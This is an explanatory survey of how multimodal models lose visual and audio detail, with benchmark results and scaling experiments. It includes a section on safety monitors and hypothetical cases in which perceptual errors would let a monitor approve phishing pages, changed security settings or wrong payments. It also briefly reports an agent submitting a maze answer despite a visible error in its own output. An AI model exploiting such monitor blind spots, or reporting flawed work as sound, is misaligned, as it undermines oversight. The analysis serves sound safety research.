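# Where multimodal models lose safety-relevant perceptual information

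## What happens between an image, a sound or a video and the model's answer?

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, sound or video as input alongside text. People use them to ask questions about photographs, transcribe calls, operate computers from screenshots and filter harmful content. Most consist of three networks in a row. An *encoder* turns pixels or sound into lists of numbers, called features. A *projector* maps these features into the input space of a language model, called the *language backbone*. The backbone processes the projected features together with the text of the question and generates the answer.

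The model can lose detail at any point along this route. Suppose a photograph of a crowd shows a small knife, and the model answers that nobody is armed. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* that the encoder may have failed to encode a detail, the projector may have degraded it, or it may have reached the last layer of the backbone without affecting the answer. The wrong answer alone does not show which of these happened, and each needs a different repair.

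### One photograph, step by step

Google's Gemma 4 models, for example, resize each image before any neural network processes it, and the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the exact rule. The rule starts from a cap of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 vectors for the image in the backbone's input. With a cap of 280, it shrinks a phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 912 by 672, about 5% of the original pixel count.

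The encoder then cuts the small image into 2,394 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and computes a feature vector for each patch, taking the other patches into account. Next, the model pools every block of three by three vectors into one, which leaves 266. The projector converts these to the format of the backbone's word vectors. The results are *visual tokens*, the vectors through which the language backbone receives an image or a video frame. The backbone processes the 266 visual tokens and the words of the question as one sequence and produces its answer one piece at a time.

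If the knife was 120 pixels long and 20 wide in the original image, it is about 27 by 5 after resizing. It may well fall inside a single visual token, which also represents everything else in a square about 210 original pixels across. The knife would be about 55 by 9 pixels with the cap at 1,120, and 13 by 2 with the cap at 70.

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the same route compactly. For an image x and a question q, with encoder E, projector P and language backbone f:

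V = E(x)

Z = P(V)

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

V denotes the features, Z the visual tokens, and emb(q) the word vectors of the question. The last line gives the probability of an answer a. The image x does not appear on the right-hand side of that line, so the backbone gets information about the image only from Z and the question.

Other models follow this plan with different numbers. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the projector merges each two-by-two block of features into one visual token, and extra connections carry features from three depths of the encoder into the first layers of the backbone. According to Anthropic's *Vision* documentation page, each visual token in Claude covers 28 by 28 pixels, and recent models shrink a 3,840 by 2,160 image to 2,576 by 1,449. OpenAI also resizes images, by rules that depend on the model and the chosen level of detail.

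Developers often take an encoder that has already gone through *contrastive pretraining*, which gives images and their own captions similar features, and attach it to an already trained language model, the backbone. The Qwen team first trained only the projector of Qwen3-VL, on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained the encoder, projector and backbone together. The Gemma team kept its encoders frozen during pretraining. The encoder is also much smaller than the backbone. Qwen3-VL uses an encoder of roughly 400 million parameters with backbones of 8 billion to 235 billion. A "larger" multimodal model therefore often has a larger backbone but much the same encoder.

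### Sound, video and native models

Audio takes a similar path. The smaller Gemma 4 models cut sound into 40-millisecond chunks, measure the energy in a set of frequency bands, and pass the measurements through an audio encoder. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), a related model that uses the same chunk length, turns each second of sound into 25 vectors. Many audio encoders come from speech recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper. They were originally trained to get the words right, so they are less likely to keep information about how the words were spoken.

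Video usually enters the model as a series of still images with time labels. By default, Google's Gemini models take one frame per second and use at most 258 tokens for each, and Google warns in its documentation that fast action may lose detail. A shove that lasts half a second can fall between two frames. If two things happen within the same gap, their order may be lost before the encoder starts. Some newer Gemini models can instead select which stretches of a video to load, and at what frame rate.

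A *natively multimodal* model is one that its developers trained on all its modalities from the start, rather than assembling it from already trained parts. The Gemma team uses the label more loosely, applying it to the whole Gemma 4 family, including models with frozen encoders. The argument for native training is that a frozen encoder cannot adapt to the language model. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes freezing the encoder as simpler training in exchange for "capped cross-modal capacity". Some native models have no encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 feeds patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the backbone through little more than one matrix multiplication.

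This mostly moves the problem rather than removing it. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) found that the first 12 of that model's 48 layers behave much like an encoder, in that they process images and sound in nearly the same way whatever text comes with them. Even the single matrix multiplication is a bottleneck of sorts, since it reduces the 6,912 colour values of a patch to 3,840 numbers. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) trained every variant from scratch on the same data with the same total compute. An encoder trained jointly with the backbone did as well as a separately pretrained one. Models without any encoder did worse on visual questions, even after the researchers enlarged the backbone by the encoder's parameter count, so the benefit came from reserving capacity for vision, not from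 extra parameters.

### Absent, inaccessible, unused

Information can go missing in three ways, and it pays to keep them apart.

Information is *absent* when the features no longer contain it. For example, a black-and-white photocopy may show a red car and a green car in the same grey, and then no reader can tell from the copy which was which.

Information is *inaccessible* when the features contain it in a form that is hard to read out, like a letter in a language the recipient never learned. A different reader could understand the letter, and so could the same reader after some lessons.

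Perceptual information is *unused* when it is easy to read out but does not affect the answer. A commuter, for example, may walk past a clear notice of a platform change and go to the usual platform out of habit. In a multimodal model, the equivalent of this habit is the *language prior*, which is what the backbone predicts from text alone.

The data-processing inequality implies that a better language backbone cannot restore absent information. It might decode inaccessible information or start to use unused information, but whether larger backbones actually do either is an empirical question.

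Let Y be the fact of interest, say whether anyone in the scene holds a knife. Let X be the image and Z the visual tokens. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures, in bits, how much the image reduces uncertainty about Y. Since the encoder and projector compute Z from X alone, without a second look at the scene,

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X).

In words: processing a signal cannot add information about where the signal came from. The same holds at each step, so I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; V) ≤ I(Y; X), where V again stands for the encoder's features. The projector cannot return what the encoder dropped, and the backbone cannot compute back what both have dropped, however many parameters it has. (A system that can crop the original image and encode the crop escapes this, because it computes a new Z.)

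The inequality only concerns the amount of information, not how easily the backbone can use it. If the projector scrambled the features by some reversible rule, I(Y; Z) would stay the same, but the backbone might be unable to extract anything from them. A model can therefore fail in practice even when mutual information is high.

The inequality also allows right answers, because the backbone can still guess Y from context and prior knowledge. If one image in a hundred shows a weapon, a model that always answers "no weapon" is right 99 times out of 100 without extracting anything from the images. If the gun itself is lost to blur but a masked figure and a cashier with raised hands are still visible, "armed robbery" is a sensible guess, because Z still carries some information about the gun through its surroundings. To measure how far guessing can go, Lee and colleagues attached a vision encoder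 to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, and tested it on MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of questions about images from many academic subjects. The model scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them, compared with 12.2% for random choice.

This is a reason to be cautious about benchmark scores in general, and especially for safety. A guess from the language prior tends to be right about ordinary scenes and wrong about the unusual ones that a monitor is meant to catch.

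Papers do not all classify these failures in the same way. Theodoridis and colleagues use *perceptual failure* for information that a linear classifier cannot find in a model's activations, and *cognitive failure* for information that it can find even though the model's answer is wrong. They add that "not encoded" in their paper means not linearly encoded, so their perceptual failures may include information that is present but inaccessible. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) use "information loss" broadly enough to cover a projector that only rearranges features. Neither "perceptual failure" nor "information loss" therefore necessarily means that the information is gone.

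### Who depends on the details

A perceptual detail is safety-relevant when changing it alone would change the right decision. For example, a man may be holding a phone or a small pistol. Someone may say "I know where you live" as a joke between friends or as a threat. One person may reach out before or after another falls. Nearly everything else can stay the same, so a summary that is 99% accurate can miss the one detail that matters. Such details are often small, brief or quiet, and sometimes someone has hidden them on purpose.

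Theodoridis and colleagues found that in simulated traffic scenes, the presence of a pedestrian or object becomes harder to read from the features of small models as it moves further away. A driving system needs that information while there is still time to brake.

Several kinds of *safety monitor*, meaning any model that watches inputs, outputs or actions for harm, depend on information of this sort:

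- A *safety classifier*, often called a guard model, labels content as safe or unsafe, for instance an uploaded photograph before another model responds to it.
- A *multimodal judge* scores or compares other models' outputs about images, audio or video. Where developers train on those scores, a judge that misses a detail can reward a model for missing it too.
- A monitor of screen-using agents checks what an AI agent does on a computer, often from screenshots. It may need to read which account a payment goes to, or whether a box next to "delete permanently" has a tick in it.

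Ordinary resizing can remove detail from screenshots. Anthropic's interface for computer use rejects screenshots above the model's size limit, so developers have to shrink them in their own software. Shrinking a 3,840 by 2,160 screenshot to fit a recent Claude model's limit reduces letters 12 pixels high to about 8 pixels. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may make mistakes with images under 200 pixels and gives only approximate counts of many small objects. It advises against using Claude without human oversight for tasks that need perfect precision.

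### Two rival expectations

There is some evidence that a larger language model improves perception. *NaViL* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) enlarged the language model and the encoder separately. With a fixed encoder, prediction error on image captions fell steadily as the language model grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Enlarging the encoder brought diminishing gains, and the paper concluded that the language model's capacity set the limit. However, a better language model predicts caption text better even when it has perceived nothing more in the image, so this result cannot settle whether a larger one perceives small visual details better.

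The competing view is that the encoder and projector limit performance. Lee and colleagues attached one fixed encoder to language models of very different sizes. On six single-image tasks from BLINK, a visual perception benchmark where guessing scores 41.9%, a 32-billion-parameter language model scored 52.6%, the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Ultra scored 56.6%, and the 743-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 scored 50.9%. Scores did not improve steadily with size, although the training set-ups also differed.

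Both could be partly right. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) found that a larger backbone and more visual tokens each reduced error on their own across 26 models, but about a third of the questions were answered incorrectly at every size and token count they tried.

If the backbone is the limit, perception errors should keep falling as it grows while the encoder stays fixed. If the encoder and projector are the limit, errors should level off. A *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal features to test whether a given fact can be read from them, should then fail on the encoder's features for the same details that the whole model misses.

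## What do the strongest models still fail to perceive?

Leading multimodal models now read printed text about as accurately as people do, but still miss details that most people notice easily. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) measured both by testing six frontier systems (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3) on 55 benchmarks and grouping the results into 34 capabilities. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the six in every row below.

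| Capability | Best of six systems | Humans | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text recognition | 98.1 | 98.0 | – |
| Documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 | – |
| Spatial reasoning in 2D | 96.0 | 95.8 | – |
| Object detection | 89.1 | – | 78.4 |
| Fine-grained discrimination | 86.1 | 96.5 | – |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 | – |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 | 61.1 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 | 57.1 |
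| Remote-sensing grounding | 26.4 | – | 75.5 |

The reference model is either a specialist built for the task or the best earlier general-purpose model. The metrics differ by capability, so the numbers can be compared within a row but not between rows.

In the pathology test, a model must outline the cell nuclei in a microscope image and name the type of each. The systems could often find the nuclei but struggled to tell the types apart. Most people without medical training would struggle too, so the low score may reflect a lack of expertise as much as a failure to see detail. The systems did far worse than a specialist at remote-sensing grounding, which means marking the region of a satellite or aerial image that a phrase describes. The score measures how well the marked region overlaps the true one. But on questions about such images, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 50.0, above the 43.9 of an earlier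 general-purpose model.

Rasheed and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a contrast between *semantic competence*, which is working out what an image means (such as what kind of place it shows or what a chart implies), and *perceptual precision*, which is measuring or reproducing what is there. They asked GPT-6 Astra, paired with an image generator, to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley. The result looked convincing, but it had five pins instead of four and different text on a banner.

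Redundancy is one plausible reason for the contrast. Many parts of the photograph suggest a bowling alley, so a model can lose most of them and still name the place, but only a few pixels show whether there are four pins or five.

The scores probably understate how well the systems perform in ordinary use, because Rasheed and colleagues favoured benchmarks on which models still have room to improve.

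### Images that need more than one look

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, built a benchmark called ActiveVision around images that no short description can capture. Its 17 tasks fall into three families:

- Scanning tasks require finding every item in a scattered set, for instance counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph.
- Tracing tasks require following a rope, path or chain of arrows through its crossings and reporting what lies along it.
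- Comparison tasks require matching details in different places, such as finding every scrap of fabric with exactly the same outline as a template.

A program draws random shapes and lines for each image, so the correct answer is known exactly. An image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic photograph. A model that summarises the photograph once and reasons from the summary will lose the positions and shapes that the answer depends on.

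Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 images and took about half a minute for each. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Longer reasoning helped little. Going from no reasoning to the highest setting raised GPT-5.5's score from 2.4% to 10.6% and multiplied its cost per image nearly a hundredfold. With no reasoning, it scored the same 2.4% when Zhang and colleagues left out the image.

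The models undercounted, and they missed a larger share as the true number rose. On tracing tasks that required an ordered list, they usually went wrong within the first one or two steps. When asked to list the differences between two panels, GPT-5.5 missed 73% of the real differences without reasoning. At its three highest reasoning settings, it missed all of them and almost always reported no difference.

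Zhang and colleagues also let three coding agents write and run their own image-processing programs. Scores rose to between 24.7% and 50.6%, with most of the gain on comparison tasks, where a program can cut out a template and measure it. Realistic textures caused errors in the programs' output, and the agents often failed to notice them. In one maze, a program misclassified a shadowed hedge as a corridor, and the agent submitted the resulting path even though the error was easy to see in its own marked-up image.

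With 85 synthetic images, small differences between models mean little, but the gap between models and humans is far too large to be chance. That gap does not mean these models are poor at images in general. The Understanding AI newsletter article *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many image tasks.

### Easy for people, hard for models

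ActiveVision predates GPT-6 Astra, and newer results suggest some of its findings are out of date. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 short questions about images. It kept only questions that three people independently answered correctly and that nobody could answer from the text alone, then removed those that models already solved reliably. It counted a question as solved if at least one of three attempts was correct, which is generous to the models.

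GPT-6 Astra came first with 65.6%, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.2%. The gain was larger on tracing lines, where GPT-6 Astra scored 84.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.0%. Every model in ActiveVision failed at a similar skill, although the images were different.

Counting improved much less. No model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions, and the average was 16.0%. In an earlier round of tests, 61.8% of them defeated all eight models on all three attempts. The next weakest abilities, with averages between 31.6% and 40.3%, were:

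- reading exactly what a text contains
- visual reasoning
- judging direction from another point of view
- recognising contours
- locating and understanding regions of text

The weak result for reading seems to contradict the near-perfect text recognition that Rasheed and colleagues measured. The results differ partly because Su and colleagues had removed the easy questions. The remaining failures are also of a particular kind, illustrated by an image of a speech bubble containing the misspelt word "cirto". Four leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, all answered "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every attempt. They gave the word that fits a shouting bubble instead of the letters in it, apparently because of the language prior.

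The same four models also all said that a cartoon fox was looking at the viewer, when its face was turned to the viewer but its eyes were looking to its side. When asked how many rings in a picture had a certain colour, they gave answers from 16 to 171. The correct answer was 106.

### Many facts at once

A model can get most individual facts right and still be unreliable when several must be right together. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptionRubrics*, tested this by having 25 models describe 1,038 crowded images. Another language model then checked each description against a list of, on average, about four essential facts and six details that models often get wrong. The score for an image is

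S = G × (share of the error-prone details that are right),

where G is 1 if every essential fact is right and 0 otherwise. A single wrong essential fact therefore reduces the score to zero.

ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite scored highest, at 70.07%. It reached 79.20% on natural scenes but only 59.07% on screenshots of websites, apps and dashboards. No model exceeded 62.61% on these screenshots. Wei and colleagues found that models got most individual facts right but got all the essential facts right much less often.

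If a model is right about each fact 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all the facts right 81% of the time when there are four, but only 36% of the time when there are twenty.

Three AI models produced the reference descriptions, people checked the result, and Wei and colleagues discarded images on which the models disagreed. This may have removed some of the hardest images. It may also favour close relatives of those three models, one of which was Seed-1.8.

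### The newest models

Progress has been fast. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra identifies assembly mistakes in photographs of IKEA furniture about 80% of the time. The best model of November 2025 scored 28% on the same test, which the research group Epoch AI tracks. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 92.4% on a Google DeepMind test of elementary skills such as counting blocks and reading signs. That test rewards models for being right every time, but some of its questions contain no image.

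Specialised images remain harder. In *VIALS-AA* (2026), Artificial Analysis' test on scientific images, Gemini 4 Carbon led by answering 103 of 161 questions (64%) correctly on all three attempts. The models could run code and inspect the images with tools, but they often went wrong even after extensive inspection.

On the classic computer-vision tasks of *MarrBench* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 60.2. One image showed a circuit board with two defects, a thin trace and a blob of solder joining two contacts. Gemini 4 Argon marked both defects, while the other two models marked only the solder.

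Models can misjudge what a visible detail implies. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows a photograph of horses pulling a plough with taut chains. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that the chains were slack. Elorian, which built the test with Scale AI, chose this photograph to illustrate failure, so the example doesn't show how often such errors happen.

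### What this could mean for safety monitors

None of these studies tested a safety monitor. The following cases are inferences from the failures above.

- A phishing page may show a bank's web address with one letter changed. A monitor that reads "cirto" as "grito" could read the bank's real address there and let the page through.
- A monitor may compare screenshots from before and after an agent's work to check that it left the security settings alone. A model that answers "no difference" when it cannot tell would approve a change that it should have flagged.
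- A drone photograph may show a large protest with one rifle in it. The model could describe the protest correctly and miss the rifle, because nearly everything else in the picture supports the harmless description.
- Before an agent sends a payment, a monitor may need to check the recipient, the amount, the account and a ticked box. It has to get all four right, and screenshots are where models did worst in the tests by Wei and colleagues.

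In the first three cases, models err towards the ordinary answer, as they do when they undercount or tend to report no difference. If monitors have the same bias, they will miss harm more often than they raise false alarms, and operators may not notice because a missed harm leaves no alert to review.

### Why closed models' scores do not show where the detail was lost

Claude Opus 5.5 failed to mark the thin trace on the circuit board, but it may still have detected it. As with the overlooked knife in the crowd, the wrong answer alone does not show at which step the detail was lost. *MarrBench* cannot determine whether such losses come from perception, memory or the programs that models write to produce their output. Su and colleagues likewise caution that a wrong answer on their test may come from misreading the task, faulty reasoning or an error by the model that grades the answers.

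Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that models "fail to pull the right visual evidence out of the image". Longer reasoning barely helped, which supports this description, but the description fits equally well whether the visual information is absent, inaccessible or unused.

To tell these apart, researchers need to probe the model's internal features. Closed models usually return only the answer, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning. Outsiders can still change the input, for example by sending an enlarged crop of the circuit board. If the model then finds the trace, the trace may have been too small in the full image, or the backbone may have attended to other parts of the image that the crop removed.

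It is also hard to tell why a closed model scores higher than its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra scored 28 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on HumanSightBench, but OpenAI may have changed the encoder, image resolution, training data and backbone at the same time. The gain is therefore not evidence that a larger language model perceives better.

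## Does a larger language model perceive better?

Researchers can test this directly with open models by training versions that differ only in the size of the language model. These experiments show that perception improves as the language model grows, up to at least 8 billion parameters. Above that size, the evidence is much more mixed, and most of it comes from finished models that differ in several ways at once.

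### Shrinking only the backbone

Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025), in *Downscaling Intelligence*, trained four multimodal models built on Qwen3 language models with 8, 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. All four started from the same SigLIP encoder, had the same type of projector and went through the same training. The training data covered every type of task in the main tests, so a lack of relevant data alone does not explain the small models' failures.

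Shrinking the language model from 8 billion to 0.6 billion parameters reduced most scores only modestly. But scores for grounding (finding the region of an image that a phrase describes) fell by 48%, and scores for perceptual similarity (judging which images look most alike) fell by 38%. Scores for science knowledge and general questions about images fell much less, which may be surprising because the language model supplies the knowledge.

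Endo and Yeung-Levy also tested the 8-billion-parameter model without images to see how much each task depended on them. In general, the more a task depended on its images, the more a smaller backbone hurt performance. ImageNet, a test of naming the main object in a photograph, was an exception. It is nearly impossible without the image, but even the smallest model did very well on it.

A smaller model might have seen less, or it might have seen just as much and reasoned worse. To separate these, Endo and Yeung-Levy split the work between two models:

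1. A multimodal model gets the image, with an instruction to write down whatever is relevant to the question.
2. A text-only language model gets these notes and the question, but not the image, and answers.

For the photograph of the crowd, the first model might note that a man by the barrier is holding a short blade, and the second would conclude that somebody is armed. If the first model leaves the blade out of its notes, the second cannot detect it.

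They then shrank one model at a time. Shrinking only the note-taker from 8 billion to 0.6 billion parameters lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points on tasks like those in training, and by 7 points on MMStar, a benchmark from outside the training data. Shrinking only the reasoner lowered accuracy by about as much. Even on MMStar questions labeled as logical reasoning, a weaker note-taker reduced accuracy about as much as a weaker reasoner.

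Besides perceiving, the note-taker has to interpret the instruction and put what it perceives into words, and a tiny language model is worse at both. The four encoders also started out identical but diverged, because training updated their weights along with everything else. Backbone size still caused the difference, but part of the effect may have come from the encoder learning less well when trained with a small backbone.

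Endo and Yeung-Levy think small models perceive less well because training on varied questions about images demands many separate visual skills, and a small model can learn fewer of them. In support, further training on 950,000 image descriptions, a single uniform task, made the small models' losses less severe. (A refined version of this training became part of their remedy, Extract+Think.) At least some of the details the small models missed were therefore probably present but inaccessible or unused.

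### The backbone against the encoder

Larger backbones also did better in the caption experiments by Tian and colleagues. Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the words of a caption, fell log-linearly as the backbone grew, so each doubling in size reduced it by about the same amount.

The best encoder size also depended on the size of the backbone. Tian and colleagues enlarged the encoder from 75 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found that the gains faded at a larger encoder size when the backbone was larger. Developers who use the same encoder in every model of a family may therefore be limiting the largest models.

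Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Bigger Encoders Always Better in Vision Large Models?*, had earlier found a similar pattern with both the encoder and the backbone frozen. They trained only the projector, connecting four encoders to Vicuna language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. After training on 10 million image-caption pairs, the losses were:

| Encoder size | Loss with 7B backbone | Loss with 13B backbone | Difference |
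|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 2.023 | 1.937 | 0.086 |
| 304 million | 1.932 | 1.839 | 0.093 |
| 632 million | 1.886 | 1.814 | 0.072 |
| 1.01 billion | 1.909 | 1.820 | 0.089 |

The largest encoder did slightly worse than the second largest, while the larger backbone improved results by about the same amount with every encoder. If the larger backbone were extracting more detail from the features, one might expect it to help more with encoders that supply more detail. A constant gain looks more like better prediction of how people word captions. This evidence is only suggestive, and comparing each backbone's loss with and without the image would be a firmer test.

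An encoder's parameter count is also a poor guide to how much visual detail it captures, because a smaller encoder can do better if it receives higher-resolution images. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a very large SigLIP2 encoder (ViT-G) that received images of 256 by 256 pixels scored 16.6 on questions about documents. A smaller one (ViT-L) that received images of 384 by 384 pixels scored 21.5 with the same language model.

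Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared the widest controlled range of backbones in *Learning to See Before Seeing*. They trained language models of 340 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on web text and attached the same kind of encoder to each. Larger models generally did better, but the gain varied by skill. Reading text and charts in images depended far more on model size than on the amount of training text. On a group of tests that included counting and spatial questions, the largest models kept improving with more training text after the small ones had levelled off.

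Han and colleagues conclude that perception depends more on the encoder and on training with images, and that visual reasoning depends more on what the language model learned from text. When they removed perception examples from the image training data, scores fell most on reading text and charts and on general questions. When they trained the language model on more code, mathematics and science, visual reasoning improved with all three encoders they tried, but perception showed no consistent trend across the encoders.

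That conclusion is about the text the backbone was trained on, not its size, so larger backbones could still read text better. The models were also weak by current standards. The 3-billion-parameter version scored only 17.7% on text and charts in the experiment with the removed examples, and the results may not carry over to models with far more training.

### Released models differ in more than size

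Most studies that find little benefit from a larger language model compare released models from the same family, such as the 2B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL (2 and 32 billion parameters). This takes much less compute than training new models, but the versions can also differ in their encoders. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) lists the encoders of four families, and *InternVL3* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists those of a fifth.

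| Family | Model sizes | Encoder parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B, 12B, 27B | 0.4 billion, same frozen weights |
| Molmo 2 | 4B, 8B | 0.4 billion, same design |
| Qwen3-VL | 2B, 4B | 0.3 billion |
| Qwen3-VL | 8B, 30B, 32B, 235B | 0.4 billion |
| InternVL3 | 1B to 14B | 0.3 billion |
| InternVL3 | 38B, 78B | 6 billion |
| InternVL3.5 | 1B to 14B, 30B | 0.3 billion |
| InternVL3.5 | 38B, 241B | 5.5 billion |

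Comparing InternVL3-14B with InternVL3-38B also means comparing encoders that differ about twentyfold in size. Gemma 3 is the only family in which all sizes receive identical encoder features.

Some of these models are also *sparse* (or "mixture-of-experts"), meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists two. The larger has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion per token. The other has 30 billion but uses only about 3 billion per token, so in one sense it is smaller than the 8B model, which uses all of its parameters.

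### A constant gap on chemistry diagrams

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *DISSECT*, offer some of the most detailed evidence that perception does not improve with size. Their benchmark has 12,000 school-level questions about chemistry and biology images, and each model answers every question in five modes:

- *Vision and text* is the normal set-up, with the image and the question.
- *Text only* leaves out the image.
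- *Vision only* prints the question onto the image, so the model has to read it there.
- *Human oracle* adds labels that people wrote, for instance naming the atoms and bonds in a molecule.
- *Model oracle* has the model describe the image first, and then answer from its own description without the image.

Kukreja and colleagues calculate two gaps from these scores. The *perception fidelity gap* is the human-oracle score minus the model-oracle score, so it measures how much the model loses because its own description is worse than the human labels. The *integration gap* is the model-oracle score minus the normal score. If this gap is positive, the model does better from its own description than from the image, so it must have perceived something that it fails to use when it answers directly.

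These are the results for InternVL3 in chemistry, as percentages and percentage points:

| | 1B | 14B | 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 15.3 | 19.5 | 21.1 |
| Vision and text | 33.6 | 54.1 | 62.4 |
| Model oracle | 43.5 | 62.1 | 68.9 |
| Human oracle | 49.1 | 67.8 | 74.6 |
| Perception fidelity gap | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Integration gap | 9.9 | 8.0 | 6.5 |

The normal score rose by 28.8 points from the smallest model to the largest. The human-oracle score, measured with people's labels for everything in the image, rose by 25.5 points, so most of the improvement was in knowledge and reasoning. Another 3.4 points came from a narrower integration gap, and none came from the perception fidelity gap.

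Kukreja and colleagues attribute the constant gap to an encoder that all the InternVL3 models share, but the *InternVL3* report shows that the 38B and 78B models use a much larger one. The gap is just as constant between 1B and 14B, where the encoder design is the same, so their observation still holds, but a shared encoder cannot explain it across all the models. If anything, the constant gap is more surprising than they thought, because an encoder twenty times larger did not narrow it either.

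A constant gap does not mean constant perception, though. A bad description only costs a model a point if the model could have answered correctly from a good one, and the 78B model could answer many more questions. Suppose that a model whose description misses the decisive detail does only as well as it does without the image. If e is the share of questions where this happens, then

perception fidelity gap = e × (human oracle − text only).

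For the 1B model, e = 5.6 / (49.1 − 15.3), or about 17%. For the 78B model, it is 5.7 / (74.6 − 21.1), or about 11%. By this rough estimate, the larger model's descriptions left out the decisive detail about a third less often.

Another problem with comparing raw scores is that larger models guess better. On the biology questions, the normal score rose from 41.2% at 1B parameters to 70.6% at 78B, while the score without images rose from 30.6% to 46.8%. More than half of the improvement in the normal score could therefore have come from the language prior and textbook knowledge.

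The exact figures in *DISSECT* may not be reliable. The paper's text gives the average perception fidelity gap in chemistry as 6.8 points for open models and 5.4 for closed ones, but the averages calculated from its main table are about 5.5 and 7.0, so closed models have the larger gap. The paper also gives results for a 4B InternVL3 model, a size that does not appear in the *InternVL3* report.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

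A test can also hide an improvement if nearly every model passes it or nearly every model fails it. *Visual Room 2.0* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is close to the first case. It has 350 images from Reddit, each with three questions about perception, such as colours, objects and the overall scene, and three about "cognition", such as sarcasm, emotions and intentions. Between the 2B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on perception and from 0.65 to 0.75 on cognition.

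The paper's interpretation is that perception has reached a "structural bottleneck". But on the simplest perception questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 86.5% and GPT-5 scored 87.0%, and a test that cannot separate these two models has little room to show that size helps. The contrast between perception and cognition also looks smaller when measured in errors, since perception errors fell by a fifth, from 20% to 16%, and cognition errors by just over a quarter, from 35% to 25%.

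*KidVis* has the opposite problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KidVis*, wrote 500 multiple-choice questions that small children can answer, such as following one line through a tangle, reading a clock or counting the legs of a cat that has five. Three children aged six to seven averaged 95.3. GPT-5 scored 67.3, and the open models scored far less:

| Family | Scores by model size |
|---|---|
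| Qwen3-VL | 34.3 (4B), 38.6 (8B), 36.3 (30B) |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.7 (4B), 30.3 (8B), 34.1 (14B), 33.8 (38B) |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 23.8 (8B), 30.1 (72B), 29.8 (110B) |

Wang and colleagues call this a "Scaling Law Paradox" and suggest that a more powerful backbone tends to produce answers that make sense over answers that match the image. This may happen with the five-legged cat, but the scores are weak evidence for it. Qwen3-VL's score drops 2.3 points from 8B to 30B, which could easily be chance with 500 questions. The 30B model is also sparse and uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time. Many open models did no better than random guessing at following lines, so their scores on that task are little evidence of how ability grows with size.

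What *KidVis* does show is that size alone is not enough. A LLaVA-NeXT model with 110 billion parameters remained 65 points behind the children.

### When the larger model does worse

Saxena and colleagues looked for *inverse scaling*, where a larger model does worse than a smaller one from the same family. They tested 19 models on 29,386 questions each. For each pair of models in a family and each type of question, they subtracted the number of questions only the larger model got right from the number only the smaller one got right. They recorded inverse scaling if the difference was at least five and the type had at least 20 questions.

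This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The larger model was ahead by at least five in 47.9%. In comparisons between only the smallest and largest models of the three families with more than two sizes, the smaller one won in 9 of 666. So a much larger model is rarely worse, and most of the cases where the smaller model wins are between models closer in size.

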